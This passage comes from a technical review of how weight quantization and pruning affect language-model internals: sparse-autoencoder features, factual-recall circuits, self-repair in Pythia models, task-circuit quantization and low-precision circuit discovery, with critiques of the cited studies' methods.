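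The regression is less useful for explaining why features are at risk. Rarity had the largest coefficient, with rarer features surviving better, but Duan warns that the predictors are correlated and the coefficients shouldn't be interpreted individually. Three of the predictors overlap exactly, because the regression uses logarithms and the logarithm of concentration is the logarithm of peak activation minus that of mean activation. Their separate effects therefore can't be determined from the data. Rarity is also hard to interpret by itself. Mean activation divided by firing rate is a feature's average strength on the tokens where it fires, so positive coefficients on both rarity and mean activation may just be further evidence that strong features survive.

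Duan's explanation is that rounding creates a floor of disturbance and only signals well above it remain readable. The survival score would produce this pattern under almost any disturbance. Suppose rounding adds to a feature's activations an independent error with variance n, and the activations themselves have variance v. The correlation between old and new activations is then

c = √( v / (v + n) )

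and c exceeds 0.9 only if n is less than about 0.23v. If every feature receives a similar amount of error, those with the least variation of their own fail first, wherever the error came from.

The same reasoning applies to Duan's comparison with pruning. Duan used magnitude pruning to remove 17.5% of Pythia's weights and about 16% of Gemma's, aiming for the same perplexity as 6-bit rounding. Largely the same features failed under both methods. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of failed features was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, whereas unrelated sets of those sizes would have overlapped by about 0.24 and 0.37. The Gemma figure understates the agreement, because 61.4% of features failed under pruning and 48.7% under rounding, and the index cannot exceed 0.79 for sets of such unequal size. Practically every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

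Duan concludes that a feature's vulnerability depends more on the feature than on the compression method. That may be right, but the experiment has no control with random noise of the same size. If noise made the same features fail, the overlap would mostly reflect how a frozen SAE detects weak signals, not the effects of quantization or pruning. Duan also leaves tests of causal effects to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses a degraded feature less.

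### Can perplexity improve while features degrade?

In Duan's main result, 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity by 5.6% but degraded 18.7% of its features. The improvement appeared in all five random samples of text, at 6.3% to 6.7%, so it isn't sampling noise. Duan suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that mild rounding may act as a kind of regularization.

The baseline perplexity is suspiciously high, however. Unrounded Gemma-2-2B scored 458 when Duan cut the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens. Pythia-70M, which is about thirty times smaller, scored 68 under the same procedure with blocks of 512. The two models divide text into tokens differently, but that can hardly explain why the larger model's perplexity was about seven times higher. When Duan repeated the test with a window of 2,048 tokens that moved forward 512 at a time, Gemma's perplexity fell to 46. *Perplexity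 Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model, also on WikiText-2 with 2,048 tokens of context.

Short blocks can explain part of the 458 but not the 46, because every token after the first window in the sliding-window test had at least 1,536 earlier tokens as context. A missing start token is a plausible cause. Gemma's training texts begin with a special start token, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu placed one at the start of every window. Duan describes cutting up one continuous stream of tokens and mentions no start token. Its absence would fit the numbers, but another fault in the set-up might too, and only a rerun with the token added would settle the question.

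Until then, the claim that perplexity can improve while features degrade is weak. It depends on a model that was predicting text about five times worse than it should, and a disturbance can accidentally help such a model. The direction of the change also varied at 6 bits, where perplexity rose by 4.0% with separate blocks and fell by 3.5% with the sliding window. Gemma's survival rates are also in some doubt, because Duan recorded its activations on the same kind of short blocks.

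A weaker version of the claim holds on Pythia, where the baseline gives no similar cause for concern. Rounding to 7 bits raised perplexity by 2.3%, which many engineers would accept, and 13.7% of features fell below the survival cutoff, though none of them was damaged in Duan's sense. So some features can blur without a large rise in perplexity, but there is no case on Pythia of features collapsing without one.

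### Why do SAEs still reconstruct Gemma 3?

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached a much more optimistic result with Google's Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. Its author applied the published SAEs to 8-bit and 4-bit versions of both and measured the fraction of variance unexplained:

| Model | FVU at 16 bits | FVU at 8 bits | FVU at 4 bits | Change in cross-entropy at 4 bits |
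|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | +2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | +2.7% |

Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. The author concludes that developers can probably reuse one set of SAEs across quantization levels, but adds that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for finding the right features, and that the next step is to compare individual features.

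The quantizers account for much of the contrast with Duan. The 4-bit versions used NF4, a format that spaces its 16 levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights and normally gives each block of 64 weights its own scale. Duan's RTN had evenly spaced levels and only one scale per output. The rise in cross-entropy allows a rough comparison. On Pythia it was 0.5% with 7-bit RTN and 3.3% with 6-bit RTN. The rise from NF4 on Gemma 3 falls between those two, far from that of Duan's 4-bit setting. In that range, 62% to 86% of Pythia's layer-4 features survived. This is only a loose guide to a different model at a different layer, but it suggests that NF4, though a better quantizer, may not have left all of Gemma 3's features intact.

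Model size explains less. Gemma-2-2B lost more features at 6 bits than the much smaller Pythia-70M, but this is a poor comparison because the Gemma baseline was unusual and the SAEs were different. Within Gemma 3, the larger model's cross-entropy rose slightly more at 4 bits than the smaller model's.

FVU compares the SAE's reconstruction with the compressed model's own activation, not with the original model's. If rounding turned every activation for French text into one for German text, FVU would stay the same as long as the SAE could reconstruct both equally well. The LessWrong post reports that quantization moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's normal error. This shows that the SAE could still reconstruct the activations after they moved, but not that the same features were active.

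FVU also adds up errors over the whole activation, so large components dominate it. An FVU of 0.004 is very low; SAEs that Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained on Pythia models missed 14% to 28% of the variance. Perhaps a few very large components make up most of the variance in Gemma 3 and any competent SAE reproduces them. If so, weak features could change a good deal within the movement that the author detected, even though it amounts to only about 0.4% to 1.5% of the total variance. Other whole-activation measures can also miss such changes. Sathyanarayanan and Xu scored quantized activations with centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations and gives 1 for a perfect match. In their worst case, the score was still 0.916 although the model's perplexity had risen more than seven-million-fold.

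The two results are compatible because a frozen SAE can reconstruct a quantized model's activations almost perfectly while many of its weaker features become noisier. Running Duan's feature-by-feature comparison on the NF4 versions of Gemma 3 would show how many of them do.

### Is rounding error just noise?

Duan's experiment lacks a noise control, but Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran one for activation quantization. In their first set of experiments, they left the weights unchanged and rounded the residual stream at one layer in 12 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They then replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size in every coordinate, or kept each error's exact size and randomized its sign.

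At low precision, the size of the rounding error is a poor guide to the harm it does. At 8 and 6 bits, rounding raised perplexity about as much as the matched noise did, but at 4 bits, perplexity was typically 2.25 times as high under rounding as under noise. At 3 bits, the rounded models kept only 0.1% of their original accuracy at copying a repeated sequence, compared with 68% with matched noise and 70% with randomized signs.

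The difference comes from what Sathyanarayanan and Xu call the deadzone, the range of values smaller than half a rounding step, which all become zero. When an extreme value makes the step larger, rounding sets many small values to zero and removes part of the signal. At 4 bits, rounding lowered the summed activation of SAE features by 2.3%, while noise of the same size raised it by 2.2%. At 3 bits, the changes were −4.0% and +2.4%. Duan's correlation ignores scale, so it could miss this kind of shift.

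Sathyanarayanan and Xu also came closer than Duan to a causal test. They wrote the full-precision values of selected features back into a quantized activation, leaving unchanged whatever the SAE could not reconstruct. Restoring the 64 most damaged features lowered the quantized model's perplexity by 26%, compared with 2% for 64 random features and no effect for the 64 least damaged. Setting the 64 most damaged features to zero instead raised perplexity by 72%. The damaged features evidently still carried information the model was using, which is a good reason not to count them as missing.

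The most damaged features in this test were mostly the most active ones. This is compatible with Duan's finding that strong features are safest, because Duan measures error relative to each feature's own variation, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu rank features by the total amount of change. A strong feature can have a large error and still keep its pattern. The overlap between damaged and active features also means that the restoration result partly reflects how much active features matter to perplexity, whether or not they are damaged. The test covers only rounded activations, and whether rounded *weights* push features downwards in the same way is an open question.

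Engineers counter the deadzone by multiplying the activation by a rotation matrix before rounding and undoing the rotation afterwards. The rotation spreads a single large value over all the coordinates. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the effect on the input to each MLP's last matrix, the most uneven input in every model they tested. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding set 93% to 98% of the input's values to zero and deleted 19% to 31% of its energy (the sum of squared values). With a full rotation, rounding set about a fifth of the values to zero and deleted 0.5% of the energy, and the remaining error behaved much more like noise.

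Even then, perplexity understated the damage. In four models of up to 4 billion parameters, with rotation and a well-tuned rounding scale, perplexity rose by between 6% and 16%, while accuracy on trivia questions without reference texts fell by between 10% and 23%. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose from 8.73 to 9.27, and accuracy on one set of questions fell from 53% to 46%. Within each model, comparing quantizers by perplexity gave the same order as comparing them by lost trivia accuracy in 33 of 34 comparisons overall. These results support Duan's general warning more firmly than Duan's own Gemma figures do, but they concern what the model can recall, not its features.

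The lost answers were mostly obscure ones. At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 43% to 51% of the answers that only it had gotten right. Three of the four models lost only 6% to 9% of the answers that all four had gotten right. Duan, by contrast, found that rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength. Both findings can be true if recalling an obscure fact depends on several ordinary features at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for why small, heavily quantized models can still write rare words but no longer define them. It suggests that each feature remains usable when blurred, but that precise combinations of many blurred features fail. The study did not examine the models' internal representations to test this hypothesis.

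### Better quantizers and models trained at low precision

Most people who run 4-bit models use a better method than plain RTN, so Duan's 4-bit row is probably close to a worst case. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran the standard versions of GPTQ and AWQ on Pythia-1.4B and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. With 4-bit weights and unrounded activations, Pythia's perplexity rose from 19.7 to 20.1 under GPTQ and 20.5 under AWQ, and its ability to copy repeated sequences hardly changed. Qwen3 held up similarly under GPTQ. Under AWQ, its perplexity rose from 19.9 to 21.0, and its accuracy at looking up a value listed earlier in the prompt fell from 48% to 38%, a larger drop than the stated uncertainty of about 6 points.

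They did not run SAEs on these versions, so the effect on features can only be inferred. GPTQ's 2% rise in perplexity is similar to that of 7-bit RTN on Pythia-70M, where 86% of layer-4 features survived. Using 86% as an estimate for GPTQ would mean relying on perplexity to predict feature damage, which Duan advises against. Because GPTQ uses sample text, it might also preserve features that are active in that text better than others. Duan's method could test this directly.

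Some models also adapt to low precision during training. Google ships versions of Gemma 4 trained this way, and *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* lists them as future work. If developers train a finished model further with rounding switched on, a frozen SAE can still be applied, but a low correlation could then mean that the extra training changed the feature's direction rather than that rounding added noise to it. If they train a model at low precision from the start, there is no full-precision original to compare it with. The nearest comparison is with a separately trained 16-bit model, which does not share its coordinates.

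## Do circuits keep working after quantization?

The steps by which a language model recalls a fact mostly keep working with 4-bit weights, though less precisely, but they stop working with 2-bit weights from a standard quantizer. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) call the first condition signal degradation and the second computation collapse, and argue that they differ in kind. On this view, a mechanism found at 16 bits may still describe a 4-bit model that gets some answers wrong, but it does not describe the 2-bit model.

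### Is the computation imprecise or broken?

Zhou and colleagues worked mainly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the analysis on three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They quantized the weights with GPTQ and tested the models on simple facts, such as the capital of a country. Llama answered 7,777 prompts correctly at 16 bits. At 4 bits it missed 2,116 of these, or 27%, while each of the other models missed about 12% of the prompts it had answered correctly at 16 bits. At 2 bits accuracy fell to zero. In the errors at 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed near the top of the model's ranking, often in the first five, but at 2 bits it ranked in the thousands and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

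To see what had gone wrong inside the models, Zhou and colleagues focused on the facts that each model knew at 16 bits and lost at 4. They first used the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the 4-bit model, the right answer still gained probability in the middle and late layers, but not enough to become the top prediction. In the 2-bit model, it did not appear at any layer.

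Zhou and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the later layers still worked. They took the residual stream vector at one layer and token from the 16-bit model and inserted it into the quantized one. At 4 bits, inserting an early-layer vector at the last token of the subject (the country's name, for instance) restored much of the correct answer's probability. At 2 bits the same replacement had no effect, so the later layers could not use even a correct input. Setting vectors to zero gave a matching result, since the 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the 16-bit model, while the 2-bit model showed no clear dependence on any.

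Measurements on single components fit this picture. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs has a gate, a number whose sign largely decides whether the neuron is on or suppressed. On the lost facts, Zhou and colleagues found:

| Comparison with the 16-bit Llama | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gates whose sign flipped | few | more than 30% |
| Overlap of the 1% most active MLP neurons (Jaccard) | high | about 0.1 |
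| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Similarity of the 50 main activation directions | above 0.8 | near 0 |
| Alignment of the error with those 50 directions | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

In the last row, the 4-bit model's alignment of 0.3 is low compared with the 2-bit model's but far above chance. Two unrelated sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would score about 50/4,096, or 0.01, on this measure. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in reading the row as evidence that the 4-bit error resembles random noise. Sathyanarayanan and Xu likewise found that low-precision error in rounded activations does more harm than noise of the same size.

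Repairs also worked better at 4 bits than at 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues quantized Llama from the first layer upwards and found that the first few layers caused much of the 4-bit damage. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the lost facts. Also amplifying the logits of the layer with the most confident logit-lens prediction raised this to 75%. Similar repairs recovered 64% to 81% in the other three models. At 2 bits, quantizing just the first two layers made Llama miss 58% of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantization of the whole model. Neither protecting sensitive weights nor using EoRA, a method that adds a small correction to each weight matrix, repaired the 2-bit model.

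The recovery rates should be compared with a baseline above zero. Zhou and colleagues selected the lost facts because one 4-bit quantization missed them, so some were probably near misses that almost any change would fix. A 4-bit AWQ version of Llama answered 28% of them correctly without any repair. The repairs did much better than that, but part of the 68% recovery rate probably reflects how the facts were selected. The amplification step makes a weak answer easier to read out but doesn't change the quantized computation.

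Some models whose mechanisms survive quantization still perform much worse. Zhou and colleagues class 3-bit Llama as only degraded, because its main activation directions partly recover in the deeper layers. Yet its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 10%, compared with 51% at 4 bits and 57% at 16 bits. A mechanism precise enough to recall a capital city may be too imprecise for a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

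### What happens to individual neurons?

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the same neurons were active, whereas most researchers studying neurons have only counted the active ones. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. They quantized the models with bitsandbytes, a popular library, to 8 bits and to its 4-bit NF4 format.

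In one count, quantization hardly changed the share of "dead" neurons, whose output stays at or very near zero on every example. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Counting dead neurons can only detect severe damage, because a neuron that fires on the wrong examples still counts as alive. The 8-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-2 had practically the same share of dead neurons as the original, but its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by 17%.

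Singh and Sajjad also counted "salient" neurons, using a gradient-based method to estimate each neuron's influence on the answer. A neuron qualified if its score on any of the yes/no questions in the BoolQ dataset exceeded 80% of the highest score in its layer. With 4-bit weights, the number rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. They suggest that quantization makes small models rely on more neurons and large models on fewer. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only five models and, as they acknowledge, Llama-2-7B behaves like the small ones. The count also pools neurons over all questions, so it would rise if the salient neurons varied more from question to question, even if each answer depended on as few as before.

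Their third count, of neuron pairs with nearly identical activations, changed more at 8 bits than at 4 in both models. In Phi-2 it fell from 907,352 pairs at 16 bits to 781,583 at 4 bits and 748,867 at 8 bits, while in Llama-2-7B it rose. Rounding the weights alone should have a smaller effect at 8 bits, but the 8-bit method also rounds most activations, which may explain the reversal. None of these counts shows whether a particular neuron kept its function, so many neurons could have changed function even where the totals stayed stable.

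Work on factual recall comes closer to answering that question. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each MLP neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer. They tested Llama3-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 9,696 questions about single facts. Most 4-bit models lost between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of accuracy, and 8-bit models generally lost less than 1. For four types of fact on which accuracy had dropped, they used the score of the 300th most helpful neuron in the original model as a threshold. Fewer neurons reached it after quantization, especially in the last layers.

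Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly degrades information stored in those late layers, but their measure can't distinguish this from damage in earlier layers. Late neurons write almost directly to the logits, so a weak signal from earlier layers would lower their scores even if their own weights were undamaged. The patching results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens in Llama, where patching in a clean early vector restored much of the answer even though the late layers remained at 4 bits. Much of the damage seen in the late layers may therefore start at the beginning of the network.

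Several other results in *Through a Compressed Lens* look like faults in the set-up. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B scored only 25.2% on single facts, compared with 73.1% for the original. But on questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", it scored 23.3%, close to the original's 24.7%. That would be unlikely if quantization had removed two thirds of the model's factual recall. The unquantized Llama3-8B scored 4.5% on the two-fact questions, while its AWQ version scored 19.6%. This gap more likely comes from differences between the released model files or their prompts than from quantization itself, since the two bitsandbytes versions of Llama scored about 3%, as low as the original. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that quantization can improve recall, perhaps by acting as regularization.

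Their preference for bitsandbytes is also doubtful. It depends largely on the two-fact test, where the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes versions of each Qwen model have identical scores to two decimal places on all three measures. Two different levels of rounding would be unlikely to produce identical scores. On single facts, 4-bit bitsandbytes did about as well as AWQ.

### How can the output hide a damaged circuit?

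Both studies of factual recall looked for damage where accuracy had dropped, but a circuit can also lose much of its function without a drop in accuracy, because other components compensate. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this self-repair hides in the Mary-and-John task. They concentrated on two kinds of attention head. Retrieval heads, like the name movers, attend to the right name and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads come later, attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit; the original study of the circuit offered only a guess about their purpose. If the retrieval heads weaken, the suppression heads have less to suppress and so subtract less, which by itself undoes part of the damage.

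Let m be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Because the residual stream is a running sum, each component i makes a direct contribution aᵢ to m. The one complication is the final normalization, which divides the whole stream by its overall size before the unembedding. That size changes when a component is damaged. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate every aᵢ with the divisor of the undamaged run and put whatever this leaves out into a remainder r:

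m = Σ aᵢ + r

Now divide the components into the damaged retrieval heads T, the copy-suppression heads C and all others O. Writing Δ for the change that the damage causes,

Δm = Σ_T Δaᵢ + Σ_C Δaᵢ + Σ_O Δaᵢ + Δr

Each term gets a name:

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H, harm | −Δm | how far the logit difference falls |
| D, deficit | −Σ_T Δaᵢ | direct contribution lost by the damaged heads |
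| R, suppression release | Σ_C Δaᵢ | how much less the suppression heads subtract |
| B, backup response | Σ_O Δaᵢ | net change in all other components |
| N, normalization change | Δr | effect of the changed divisor |

Substituting gives −H = −D + R + B + N, or

H = D − R − B − N

The equation holds by definition because N absorbs anything left over, so it can't be evidence for self-repair. Gupta and colleagues' finding is the size of each term. When they set the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL to zero, weaker suppression from the suppression heads restored 0.32 logits, the backup response added 0.51, and normalization added about 0.14, for a total repair of 0.97 logits.

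They then quantized the weights of the ten strongest retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits and left the rest of the model unchanged. These heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54 because release, backup and normalization restored the other 1.16, about two thirds of the loss. Before quantization, the logit difference was 4.31, which made "Mary" about 74 times as probable as "John". Quantization reduced this ratio to about 43, and without any repair it would have fallen to about 14. Measuring only the output would show a loss of 13%, although the quantized heads had lost a contribution equal to 39% of the original difference.

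Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the rounding in this experiment poor by stretching the range of allowed values threefold on one side, which left fewer levels where the weights were. For weights spread evenly around zero, this roughly doubles the gap between levels and makes 4-bit rounding about as coarse as 3-bit rounding. The example shows that repair also follows damage from quantization, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a sensible 4-bit quantizer does. With well-chosen gaps, even quantizing 40 retrieval heads in Pythia-1.4B, or 170 in Pythia-2.8B, did not produce a deficit of half a logit.

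### Does self-repair weaken in larger models?

Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal deficits. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia-410M, the rest of the network made up about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above its original value. In Pythia-12B, the same deficit left the logit difference about 0.38 below its original value.

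A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and ablations that produced a deficit of about 0.8 logits in each model. The results, in logits, show where the repair came from:

| Pythia model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalization N | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
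| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. The repaired share drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and changes little on either side. The smaller models differed in how they repaired the damage. Suppression release accounted for most of the repair at 410M, and the backup response accounted for nearly all of it at 1B and 1.4B.

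Gupta and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the first route. The copy-suppression heads in the undamaged 410M model subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so there is more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favor the right name too strongly in their middle layers and need suppression to correct it. The logit lens shows such an overshoot in the four smaller models and none in the two largest. However, the overshoot disappears if one compares the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of with the other name. The hypothesis also can't explain the 1B and 1.4B models, which repaired the damage with almost no release.

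The backup heads still matter in large models. When Gupta and colleagues held the main ones at their undamaged outputs, so that they couldn't adjust, harm in the 12B model rose by 0.30 logits, much more than the net attention response of 0.07. Perhaps other heads change in the opposite direction and cancel most of the help, but they have not tested this. In the 1B model, blocking the main backup head alone added only 0.10 logits of harm. Blocking the suppression heads as well brought harm to 0.82, about the size of the deficit. One form of repair can apparently replace another, which makes the contribution of any single head hard to measure.

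Quantizing the retrieval heads showed a similar trend with model size. Gupta and colleagues used well-chosen rounding steps and quantized enough heads in each model to bring the deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. It also rose in Meta's OPT models, from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to Pythia's training. The small models repaired quantization damage less completely than ablation damage. In Pythia-410M, ablation of a similar size had left no harm, so ablation experiments may exaggerate how well a small quantized model can compensate.

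The pruning results are less clear. Gupta and colleagues removed half of each model's attention heads at random, always sparing the copy-suppression heads. They compared ordinary random choices with "unlucky" ones, selected from up to 200,000 draws because they removed the most of the ten strongest retrieval heads. After the unlucky choices, the remaining network repaired part of the deficit at every model size, but less in larger models. After the ordinary choices, average repair was close to zero and showed no steady trend with size. Pruning half the heads also removes many potential backups, which may be why repair was weaker here than after targeted damage.

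These experiments cover one task, with prompts built from 30 templates, and one trained model of each size. The stated uncertainties describe variation between prompts, not between training runs. All the interventions left the copy-suppression heads undamaged, whereas ordinary quantization rounds every head and every MLP. Repair might be weaker or different when the components that provide it are imprecise too.

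The paper's evidence does not fully support its subtitle, which says that compression hurts more as models grow. Gupta and colleagues equalized the deficit first, then measured how much of it reached the output. The total harm from quantizing a model also depends on the size of the deficit, which may be smaller in larger models. Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models generally lose less accuracy under pruning. On factual recall, *Through a Compressed Lens* reports greater losses in smaller models of the same family, but its figures for 4-bit Qwen2.5 show hardly any difference. With AWQ, the 7B model lost 2.7 points and the 14B model lost 2.5. With bitsandbytes, they lost 2.5 and 2.8.

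If the trend holds beyond this task, normal output from a small quantized model is poor evidence that the original circuit is intact, because repair could have hidden almost any moderate damage. Output would be better evidence in a large model, but most circuit research uses small ones.

### Can a quantizer protect the weights that a task needs?

Circuit research has also influenced the design of quantizers. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep a small set of task-relevant weights at 16 bits and round all the others. They choose the set by giving each weight w the score

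s = |w| · |∂L/∂w| · |ŵ − w|

where L is the model's loss on examples of the task and ŵ is the weight after trial quantization. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplied by the rounding error ŵ − w, it estimates how much rounding this one weight will change the loss. The gradient-based methods for finding circuits use the same approximation, except that they multiply the gradient by a change in an activation. The extra factor |w| favors weights whose complete removal would matter.

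Xiao and colleagues typically kept about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest with GPTQ. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared the result with plain GPTQ and with SliM-LLM, the best of the existing mixed-precision methods they tested:

| Method | Average bits per weight | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9% | 26.8% |
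| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1% | 34.8% |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 2.10 | 36.1% | 49.2% |

MMLU questions have four options, so GPTQ's 26.8% is close to guessing. This agrees with the 2-bit collapse that Zhou and colleagues observed on a closely related model. They concluded that a collapsed model needs its computation rebuilt, for example by fine-tuning. Here, however, a small change in which weights were rounded recovered more than half of the lost MMLU accuracy without any training. Zhou and colleagues may have protected the wrong weights. Nobody has run their diagnostics on a model quantized this way, so it is unclear whether such a model has escaped collapse or is a mixture of working and broken parts. Quantizing to 2 bits doesn't by itself determine whether the computation survives.

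These results do not prove that the protected weights are the task's circuit. Xiao and colleagues use "weight circuit" loosely, for any set of weights associated with performance on a task, and they did not test whether the same heads and connections carry out the task after quantization. Many of the protected weights may also be useful for everything the model does. When the examples came from general text instead of the task, the method still beat SliM-LLM by 7.2 points on the humanities part of MMLU at 2 bits. Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for different tasks share many components also supports this possibility.

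### Can one find circuits at low precision?

Quantization can also speed up the search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, took 99 minutes to analyze the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, first tried to speed it up by rounding all weights and activations from 32 bits to 8, but the search then failed almost completely. Removing a single connection often changes the activations by less than one rounding step, so the change is lost. Even a change large enough to register can disappear when the model adds it to a much larger number, because their 8-bit format keeps only a few significant digits.

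Their solution, per-attention-head quantization (PAHQ), uses 32 bits for the head whose connection is being tested, 8 bits for the other heads and 16 bits for the MLPs. This cut the time to 21 minutes and reduced memory use by about a third. Wang and colleagues then judged the circuits by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and by faithfulness. AUC compares the search with a circuit that researchers had already described. It is the chance that the search ranks a random connection from that circuit above a random connection outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

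| Task | AUC: full precision / PAHQ / all 8-bit | Faithfulness: full precision / PAHQ / all 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.27 |
| Greater-Than | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.40 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.95 / 0.89 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.31 |

PAHQ's circuits are close in quality to the full-precision ones, with a loss of 0.02 to 0.06 in AUC and 0.04 to 0.07 in faithfulness. They may still contain different connections, because two searches can match a published circuit equally well and differ from each other. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the PAHQ and full-precision circuits overlap, or how much the results vary over repeated searches. Such results can vary widely even when the model and precision stay the same. They also tried PAHQ on larger GPT-2 models, but full-precision ACDC was too slow there to provide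 a comparison.

PAHQ could still measure a head's role while most other heads ran at 8 bits, which is modest evidence that circuits tolerate 8-bit precision in the heads around them. At 4 bits it no longer could, and the AUC on the Mary-and-John task fell to 0.61.

The failure of the all-8-bit search is just as relevant to comparing circuits before and after quantization. A connection may seem to have vanished from the quantized model only because the arithmetic is too coarse to register its effect. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by rounding the weights but running all calculations at 32 bits. That works for weight quantization, which changes only the stored weights. But if a model also rounds its activations in normal use, the coarse arithmetic is part of the model, and removing it would mean studying a different model.

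## What does pruning do to features?

Pruning removes some weights completely, whereas rounding changes almost all of them slightly, so the damage from pruning depends mostly on which weights are removed. When Wanda or SparseGPT zeroes half of a model's weights, an SAE trained on the original model usually still works on the pruned copy, but after magnitude pruning at the same sparsity it often works much worse. Gupte and colleagues explain this difference with perturbation energy, which accounts for the poor results of magnitude pruning but not for which of the other two methods preserves features better. It is harder to tell how many features the pruned model itself still has, because the main study of that question probably used the wrong baseline.

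### Which weights can a layer lose?

Take one layer with weight matrix W, input u and output x = Wu. Pruning changes the matrix by ΔW, which shifts the output by δ = ΔW u. The perturbation energy is the average squared length of this shift over some sample text:

ε² = E‖ΔW u‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

E stands for the average, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry of Σ is the average product of two inputs, E[uᵢuⱼ]. The diagonal therefore holds each input's mean square, and the other entries record whether two inputs tend to rise and fall together. For one output with two inputs, whose weights change by d₁ and d₂, the formula becomes

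ε² = d₁² Σ₁₁ + d₂² Σ₂₂ + 2 d₁ d₂ Σ₁₂

Suppose two independent inputs have mean zero, mean squares of 100 and 1, and weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Removing the smaller weight produces a mean squared error of 0.1² × 100 = 1 in the output, while removing the larger one produces 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which causes four times as much error. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, giving scores of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and removes the larger weight because its score is lower.

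Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, so it misses correlations between inputs. Suppose now that the second input always equals −1/10 of the first. The mean squares are still 100 and 1, but Σ₁₂ is −10, so removing both weights adds a mean squared error of 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25. Wanda's separate estimates add up to 1.25. SparseGPT uses all of Σ and also adjusts the weights it keeps. It could remove the larger weight, lower the other from 0.1 to 0.05, and leave the output unchanged.

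To connect this energy to an SAE, Gupte and colleagues assume that the SAE is smooth. If its input moves by some distance, its reconstruction f(x) moves by at most L times that distance. Pruning moves the activation by δ and the reconstruction by at most L‖δ‖, so the gap between them grows by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. Squaring and averaging gives

E‖x′ − f(x′)‖² ≤ ( √E₀ + (1 + L) ε )²

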